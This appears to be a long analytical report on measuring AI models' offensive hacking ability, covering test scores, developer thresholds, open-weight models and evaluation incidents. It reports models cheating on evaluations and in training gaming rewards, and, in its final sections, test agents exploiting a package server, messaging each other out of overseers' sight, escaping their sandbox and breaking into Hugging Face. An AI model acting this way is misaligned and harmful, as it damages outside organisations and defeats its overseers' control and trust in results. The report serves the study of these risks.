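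AISI does not claim that the models could do the same to a real company. An attacker would have to get past the AI developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the target and avoid or outpace its security team. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human hacker, so its results leave out a plausible kind of misuse in which a skilled person does the parts that the model does badly.

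In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying that the result did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh nevertheless warned that it is "perhaps likely" that some British company networks are already open to an unaided attack by the newest models. His warning goes further than AISI's conclusion and is based on the NCSC's experience of how organisations protect themselves in practice. Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, so a model could do widespread damage without defeating a fully hardened target. This reasoning is sensible, but the test supports only part of it. The rest depends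 on how many organisations have weak security and no team able to respond, and Haigh gave no figure for that.

Haigh therefore advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it. He also advised them to watch continuously for intruders, rehearse their response and take offline any old systems they can't update or monitor. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said the urgency was. His warning about old risk analyses also applies to organisations that test models, including AISI, whose sandboxing toolkit dates from August 2025.

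Haigh also expected the protection from developers' safeguards to be temporary, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards. Citing AISI, he put open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier in cyber ability. In July 2026 AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for two recent open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap is four to six months, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and March 2027. Haigh said only that they would probably have comparable abilities during 2027.

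## How far the test scores can be trusted

Many test scores, like the Zero Energy results, may be too low because models could do better with larger budgets. Cheating can make scores too high, because a model may get credit for a task without using the skill it is meant to measure. Even an accurate score may poorly predict what would happen in a real attack. Estimates of growth depend less on the size of an error than on whether it changes from one generation of models to the next.

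### Small budgets make models look weaker

Until late 2025, stopping an agent early had little effect on its score, because many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this changed with the models released in November 2025. AISI raised its budget to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular let agents take 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in the field. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

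Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

s(B) = s(B₀) + k·log₂(B / B₀)

AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

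With the 50-million cap, AISI still paid only about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of extra computing on tests of hacking and of other skills. Ten models made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. "Still improving" meant gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. Some other tests showed almost no gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large computing budget added 0.3 percentage points. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as a hacking agent can by trying out an attack.

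*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests agents on real software, found that raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes helped substantially, but raising it from 60 to 90 helped less. This is compatible with AISI's rule, under which the second increase should bring a smaller gain because it is only about 0.6 of a doubling.

In AISI's summer study, allowing 50 million tokens per task raised the best models' 80% time horizon from two hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which made the growth trend 60% steeper. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the lower token cap, it would double every 2.9 months on the steeper trend (4.7 / 1.6) and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold.

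The calculation is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the models in the summer comparison. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, because it is longer than AISI's longest task. It is safer to conclude that the cap hides some growth than to say how much.

AISI explains the effect by the number of tokens that long tasks need. In its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens N that an agent needs rise with the human time t roughly as:

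N ∝ tᶜ, with c between 0.7 and 1.0

A week-long task would take billions of tokens, so the cap limits the newest models most, because only they have a chance of solving the longest tasks. When the budget was made 20 times larger, the horizon grew about sevenfold. It would have grown at least 20-fold if models failed only because they ran out of tokens, so they must also fail long tasks for other reasons.

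Testers may be getting better scores by spending more, but an attacker could easily afford AISI's larger budget, which is under $60 an attempt and far less than the cost of a day of an expert's time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. A model may be doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a human did it, or its cost may be rising relative to a human's for the same job. That relative cost can only rise so far before the model becomes too expensive to use.

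METR (2026) recommends a measure that accounts for spending wherever extra spending greatly improves the score, but many tests still use a single tight limit. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has realistic networks but stops agents after two hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than five. AISI has also warned that software bugs and weak tools can lower scores, and a larger budget does not necessarily fix either.

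### Cheating can make models look stronger

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it without being prompted to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating that AISI showed in a chart. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted the attempts using another AI model, which read the transcripts and marked suspicious runs and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it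 against cases they had found by hand. It can still miss cheating, so AISI treats the rates as minimums.

The cheating rates include failed attempts. AISI staff read transcripts to check that cheating has not raised the scores in its published capability results. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. However, staff can only rule out cheating that they recognise, and the models' output gives them little help. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating.

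CAISI also found successful cheating, in both coding and hacking tests, when it searched its old transcripts with an AI tool. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, it counted three cases by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by nine other models. Four cases are too few to change the overall results, but AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A worst case shows roughly how much cheating could distort a time horizon. Suppose that all of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had succeeded unnoticed, and that they were equally common in short and long tasks. A measured success rate of 80% would then correspond to a true rate of about 66%, so the true odds of success would be about two to one instead of four to one. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, the measured horizon would be about twice the true one. At the February growth rate, that error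 equals 4.7 months of progress.

An error of that size could create a continuing trend only if cheating became more common or more successful with each generation of models. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tries to cheat, and thinks the developer's training methods have a large influence on this. But all five models it compared date from 2026, so the comparison can't show whether older models cheated less. Even if they never cheated, the worst case would explain only one doubling.

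Cheating is also a security problem, because a model that ignores the rules may act on systems outside the exercise. At AISI's rates, about 8 to 14 of every 100 runs would include at least one attempt to break the rules. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 is for actions against the wrong target, a much narrower category.

In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. AISI published this account four days before it began the July evaluation.

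### What a hacking score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both then at the technology company Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that testers often treat a hacking score as a measure of danger. They divide risk assessment into identifying a possible harm, estimating its frequency and estimating its severity. A capability test identifies a harm and helps somewhat in estimating its frequency. It doesn't measure whether criminals will adopt an AI tool, which depends on whether the tool saves them money, lets them attack more victims, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection.

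The paper's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write convincing emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper suggests that writing the emails was probably never what limited scammers.

They also asked three models from 2024 or earlier for help with 100 routine technical steps that an attacker might need. The models complied at least 90% of the time and answered 33% to 55% of the requests correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because this help mostly sped up work that people could already learn to do.

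They consider the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection looks stronger after 2026. A tester who had ignored autonomous hacking because criminals were not yet using it would have had no earlier scores to compare the spring models against.

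*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), makes a related criticism. It draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and concludes that tests focus on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in. A trend based mainly on exploitation may therefore exaggerate how fast the whole range of skills is growing. On Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, for example, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor.

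Later tests address part of the criticism by using real software and devices. The most ambitious is Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, from June 2026, in which models attack phones, routers, databases and other systems with their normal defences in place. Irregular does not plant weaknesses or tell the model where to look. It sets the goal and the starting position, then uses a hidden flag to check whether the model succeeded.

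As with Zero Energy, the testers don't know the solution in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each task is from features such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly experts have already searched it for flaws. After the runs, it compares its predictions with the models' results. A single prediction can be badly wrong, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set of tasks. It also gives separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a real vulnerability without reaching the goal.

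Irregular says that models found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems and that it is reporting these to the manufacturers. In one test, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information on a mobile device. If the account is accurate, models can do more than solve puzzles that a test designer has prepared.

Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that older tests are no longer enough. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of its tests. Irregular reports "measurable jumps" between generations of models but has published no scores for individual models, so outsiders can't calculate a growth rate or check the claim.

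*CyberGym-E2E* provides separate evidence that models' success on real software is not due only to remembering published vulnerabilities. Models' success rates did not differ measurably between vulnerabilities published before their training data ended and those published later, though a small effect of memory could have gone undetected.

In the summer of 2026, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers were measuring "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so he has a commercial interest in how such tests are judged. Testing models on more realistic targets can meet his objection, but it can't show how many criminals will use a model or how much harm they will do.

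AISI and Irregular have begun to provide some of the economic evidence that Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked for. They calculate the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to work, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Testers can use the lowest point to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal, but this leaves out the risk of getting caught.

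### Why good tests are hard to renew

Other tests besides AISI's timed tasks have become too easy for models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Slater said that Armadin's agents, with additional training and human expertise, had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Irregular found that some recent models had solved most of its existing tasks, even hard ones. No model had solved anything in its new set of longer attack scenarios, so a tester can't rank models with either set.

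Designing the tasks is a much bigger part of the problem than the price of running the models. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. By contrast, five months of work went into Zero Energy. For FrontierCyber, Irregular needed racks of physical devices and a way to return each one to the same state before every run.

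Tests based on unknown vulnerabilities are especially hard to maintain. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research showing that experts can need months to find one. If the tester reports it, the manufacturer can fix it, but models may then learn about it from public sources, and the task no longer measures whether they can discover it themselves. If the tester keeps it secret, the product's users remain exposed, and anyone who breaks into the tester's systems could steal a working attack. Irregular reports the vulnerabilities it finds and accepts that its tasks will become less useful over time.

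FrontierCyber is poorly suited to measuring growth. Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. It warns that a result from June cannot be compared with one from September, even on the same version, because the tasks may have become easier as new knowledge spread. AISI's fixed tasks allow comparisons over years, but models eventually solve them all. Testers therefore have to choose between a realistic test and a stable one, or run both.

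Realistic tests can also be harder to secure. Slater told Axios that models are getting better at attempting to break out of isolated environments, which makes it harder to test them away from real systems.

### Which conclusions about growth survive

Hacking ability still appears to have grown quickly after allowing for all three problems. AISI gave every model the same budget in its timed tasks, so small budgets can't have created the upward trend. Some of the growth may reflect efficiency, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer tokens for hacking tasks they can solve, but greater efficiency also helps attackers. In the worst case, undetected cheating could account for about one doubling, but even the slower of AISI's two estimates, a doubling every eight months, implies three doublings in two years.

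Any estimate of the doubling time depends on the test conditions as well as the models. The 4.7-month estimate applies to particular tasks under a particular budget cap, and growth was probably faster with larger budgets. The evidence is also much better for finding and exploiting weaknesses than for staying hidden, so it does not show that every hacking skill grew at the same pace.

The scores also do not show that cybercrime has grown as fast as the models' abilities. That limitation matters less for the security of the tests themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda question whether criminals will use the models, but a tester has already chosen to run one, given it hacking tools and told it to attack. Harm to outsiders then depends on where the model directs its attacks and whether the tester's barriers stop it.

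## Forecasts and thresholds: how the growth was anticipated, and what happened

Testers have to write their security rules before they know how strong next year's models will be. They can extend a measured trend to estimate when models will gain an ability. They can also set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards when a model reaches it. AISI has mostly published trends, and developers have mostly published thresholds.

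### Extending a trend

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that growth will continue at the same rate and that the test will go on measuring the same thing. Errors in the rate compound. If a tester plans for the length of hacking tasks to double every eight months and it really doubles every 4.7, models will handle tasks about twice as long as planned after one year and more than four times as long after two:

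2^(12/4.7 − 12/8) ≈ 2.1

2^(24/4.7 − 24/8) ≈ 4.3

Percentage scores are harder to extrapolate than time horizons because they cannot exceed 100. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Another 49-point gain is impossible, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate the odds of success instead, which rose about 8.6-fold, from 0.37:1 to 3.2:1. A second rise of the same size would bring the score to about 96%, leaving little room to measure further progress. Two results are also too few to establish a reliable trend. OpenAI gave no numerical forecast, but expected later models to "continue on this trajectory".

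Scores can also stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, shows most models scoring below 25% on the public Cybench tasks through late 2024, while the best score a year later was 82%. On Irregular's own hard tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. An S-shaped success curve produces this pattern. A model can improve a lot before it solves its first hard task, so a tester who sees only zeros can't tell whether the next model will fail too.

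Irregular judged at the time that models could not yet carry out a fully autonomous intrusion because they had trouble planning over thousands of steps, keeping track of a network and recovering from dead ends. It did not say when this might change and was wary of relying on these weaknesses for security. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which requires all three skills but takes place on an undefended network. Within about half a year, several of the weaknesses Irregular had described had become much less of an obstacle.

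### How developers set thresholds

A developer can set a threshold without predicting when a model will reach it, but it has to describe the dangerous ability correctly in advance, and its tests have to detect that ability before someone gets hurt.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares four kinds of threshold. Developers can base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A threshold based on the likelihood or severity of harm is closest to what matters but hard to estimate. Developers can also base thresholds on particular attack scenarios, though it is difficult to cover all the important ones. For cyber risk, most developers choose a capability threshold as a compromise, because capabilities track risk better than computing power does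 and developers can test for them.

Developers use threat modelling to decide which abilities matter. They start from a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and work out who might cause it, what resources they would need and which steps the attack would involve. They then design tests for the steps that hold attackers back and that AI could help with most. The Forum advises developers to update their threat models as attackers adopt new techniques.

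Most of this analysis concerns human attackers, though some company frameworks also cover unintentional hazards from a model's hacking ability. In February 2026, a few months before the summer's incidents came to light, the Frontier Model Forum described capture-the-flag exercises as having "a strictly controlled testing environment for safety" and said that cyber ranges can provide a secure testing ground. The limitations it listed for these tests concern the accuracy of the scores and don't include the risk that an agent might harm outsiders during a test.

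As of January 2026, the Forum listed cyber thresholds for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most are variations on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing a whole attack without human help. Google DeepMind has a named level, "Cyber uplift level 1", for a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough that the additional expected harm is severe. Anthropic's entry has no named level and describes a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. The Forum's list doesn't give the safeguards attached to any company's threshold, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had committed to particular safeguards at that point.

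The thresholds are also hard to compare. A model would reach Meta's first cyber threshold if it could automatically break into a company-sized network protected by best practice, such as one with every security update installed. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called Critical, but a model can reach Microsoft's by giving meaningful help to a low-skilled attacker, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do by itself. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave much to the developer's judgement, and that companies don't agree on what counts as best practice in security.

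### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. In the April 2025 version, the company wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks.

A model reaches the framework's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

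A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working attacks from them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High cybersecurity rating. On 5 February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first model with that rating, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High as a precaution.

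On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated all earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold, 25 days after the August warning and just under seven months after the first High rating. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

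These are the dates when OpenAI made decisions about models that already existed, so a threshold gives outsiders little advance notice. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it does not mean that OpenAI will withhold the model.

Under the procedure OpenAI described when it updated the framework in 2025, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards are adequate. An internal advisory group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company therefore sets the threshold, judges whether its own model has crossed it and decides what to do next. Its judgement of Astra has some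 outside support, because AISI later found that Astra's Zero Energy results were consistent with a Critical rating.

Outside testers can still disagree about the rating, as Irregular's more cautious verdict on Astra suggests. The industry has no agreed standard for a "hardened" target, so two testers could agree on what the model did but not on whether it met the definition.

For the public version, OpenAI added protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cyber security. When an action is flagged, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may have to review it, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A tester who asks for cyber safeguards to be switched off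 may lose some of this protection in the runs that need it most.

The Critical threshold is also too high to use as a trigger for tighter test security. AISI began its July evaluation 13 days before OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, and agents in that evaluation went beyond the exercise. An agent can harm an outsider whose computer has ordinary weaknesses without needing a zero-day in a hardened system. Testers would need a lower threshold, perhaps the point at which a model can break into a small, undefended network. Mythos Preview would have met that threshold in April and triggered stricter isolation.

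### When open-weight models catch up

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the time open models take to catch up is also a forecast of when an ability will become available without safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matches each open model with an earlier closed one that performed similarly and counts the months between their releases. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

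AISI also ran the open models on The Last Ones, a simulated network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these comparisons. Its earlier estimate, for open models released between January and September 2025, was six to ten months. AISI considers the result from The Last Ones weaker evidence because it has few such networks. V4-Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so the overall estimate fits GLM-5.2, the leading open model, better than V4-Pro, its nearest rival.

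A lag of L months can be converted into a difference in ability if the length of tasks that models complete doubles every D months:

G = 2^(L/D)

G is how many times as long the closed model's tasks are. At AISI's February rate (D = 4.7), a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, and a lag of six to ten months means 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. This is only an illustration, since AISI compared success rates and steps completed rather than task lengths, but it shows that a lag of a few months matters a great deal when growth is fast.

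*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of what appears to be the Lyptus study, puts GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That gap falls within AISI's July range and equals the study's doubling time since 2024, so GLM-5 would have handled tasks about half as long as those models could.

Open models may also be cheaper to attack with. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also much weaker on the range, so its price per run is a poor guide to the price of a successful attack.

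This kind of forecast is difficult mainly because testers can measure the lag only for abilities that open models have already reached. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, from about June 2026, cites AISI as saying that open models could soon gain similar abilities. "Soon" is too vague to score, but the next leading open model gives some indication.

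That model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

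On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. Open models were therefore little more than three months behind in achieving a first success. They were further behind in reliability, because Kimi K3's average was still below the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged in April. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

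CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. The institutes call their assessment preliminary, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

Haigh predicted for the NCSC that open models will probably match Astra during 2027, as quoted by Help Net Security. He assumed a lag of four to six months, but the end of 2027 is almost 16 months after Astra's release, so he could be right even if open models took more than twice as long as he assumed. The wide window makes the prediction less useful to a defender who needs to know whether to prepare for January or December.

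### Expectations and outcomes

The table lists the main expectations by date. AISI did not intend its doubling times as predictions, but a tester who planned around them would have been using them as forecasts.

| When | Who | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Peters | Task length doubles every 5 months | AISI measured 4.7 months in February 2026 |
| November 2025 | AISI | Task length doubles every 8 months | AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026 |
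| Late 2025 | Irregular | Models fall short of fully autonomous intrusions, with no date for a change | Mythos Preview completed a small, undefended simulated network in April 2026 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Any new model could reach High | OpenAI treated a model as High on 5 February 2026 |
| February 2026 | AISI | Task length doubles every 4.7 months | Two spring models exceeded the trend |
| About June 2026 | AISI, in MLex | Open models could soon match Mythos | Kimi K3 completed one attack in July but trailed well behind |
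| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra might be Critical | OpenAI declared it Critical on 1 September |
| During 2026 | AISI, in Engadget | No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it |
| December 2026 | NCSC | Open models comparable to Astra during 2027 | Not yet known |

None of these expectations clearly overestimated the models' ability. The warning about open models comes closest, but it had no deadline. OpenAI's December assumption was a precaution, and would have been sensible even if no model had reached High for another year. The evidence that people overestimated harm is stronger. For example, the expected wave of AI-written phishing did not appear in the FBI's 2023 figures.

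The pattern is weaker evidence than nine rows might suggest. Four of them come from AISI, and the same two spring models proved more than one expectation wrong. Nearly all the forecasters build, test or defend against these models for a living, and the press is more likely to report AI beating a forecast than falling short of one.

AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy range is the most revealing of the failed forecasts, because AISI built the range after Mythos Preview's results in April had already shown that its estimates could be too low. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted by Engadget, that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Testers can allow for such errors by securing their tests for a stronger model than they expect, much as OpenAI planned for the High threshold before any of its models had reached it.

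## Incidents at AI developers and their contractors

OpenAI planned its product safeguards for models stronger than the ones it had, but did not secure its own tests to the same standard. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and in September it reported a fourth. OpenAI's agents had defeated controls, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that the testers did not know was open.

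### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which an agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. It had trained the research model for persistence and did not intend to release it. The cyber classifiers were off, as is usual in such tests.

OpenAI described the intended isolation in a technical report on 26 August. Each agent worked in its own container, without a direct internet connection. It could install software through an internal package server, which fetched the software for it. Many agents shared one login for this server, so supposedly separate agents could come across one another there. The server also connected them indirectly to the internet.

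On 8 July, agents began to reach the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server. They also used the server to leave each other messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

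Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could have solved as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI says the agents were interested in Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. On this account, they attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags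 and received full marks.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also used an account at another, unnamed service for storage and broke into a customer's container at Modal, a cloud provider. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached.

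Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack by OpenAI's agents, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They started with commercial models, but the providers' classifiers blocked their requests for containing real attack commands, so they switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack without such classifiers in place.

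Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test, and did so only because other agents had triggered the alert.

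Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. On 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had reached customer data. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

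Of the published cases, this one comes closest to an agent breaking out of a sandbox that worked as intended. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container, then got past OpenAI's outbound network controls. But not every stage required exceptional skill. OpenAI calls the environments the agents attacked hardened, yet the route into Hugging Face began with credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet.

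### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, when agents misused the same package server during training. In training, unlike testing, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks so that it learns to do them better. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw the improvised messages and the forbidden internet access.

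Agents in training also acted on an outside service, Hugging Face. On 13 May one agent used a stranger's exposed credential to search the platform for a missing file. On 26 May other agents used six such credentials and created material on the platform with some of them. None of these agents was taking a hacking test, so a company that tightened security only for formal cyber evaluations would have missed all of this activity. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion.

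Training may also have taught the research model to behave this way. OpenAI found tasks in which a model had earned a reward by accessing the hidden answer or by taking control of parts of the system it was not supposed to use. The rate of such probing rose over the course of one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it trains on too large a scale to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

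The warnings became more serious in late June. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI discovered how much control the agents had only after this outage, and then took the server offline and repaired the flaw. It allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

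The agents' quick return is good evidence of their capability, since they needed about a day to find another hole after OpenAI closed the one it knew about. OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts also provides evidence about its security. Forty-six days passed between 26 May and the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI acknowledges that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that agents were communicating with each other.

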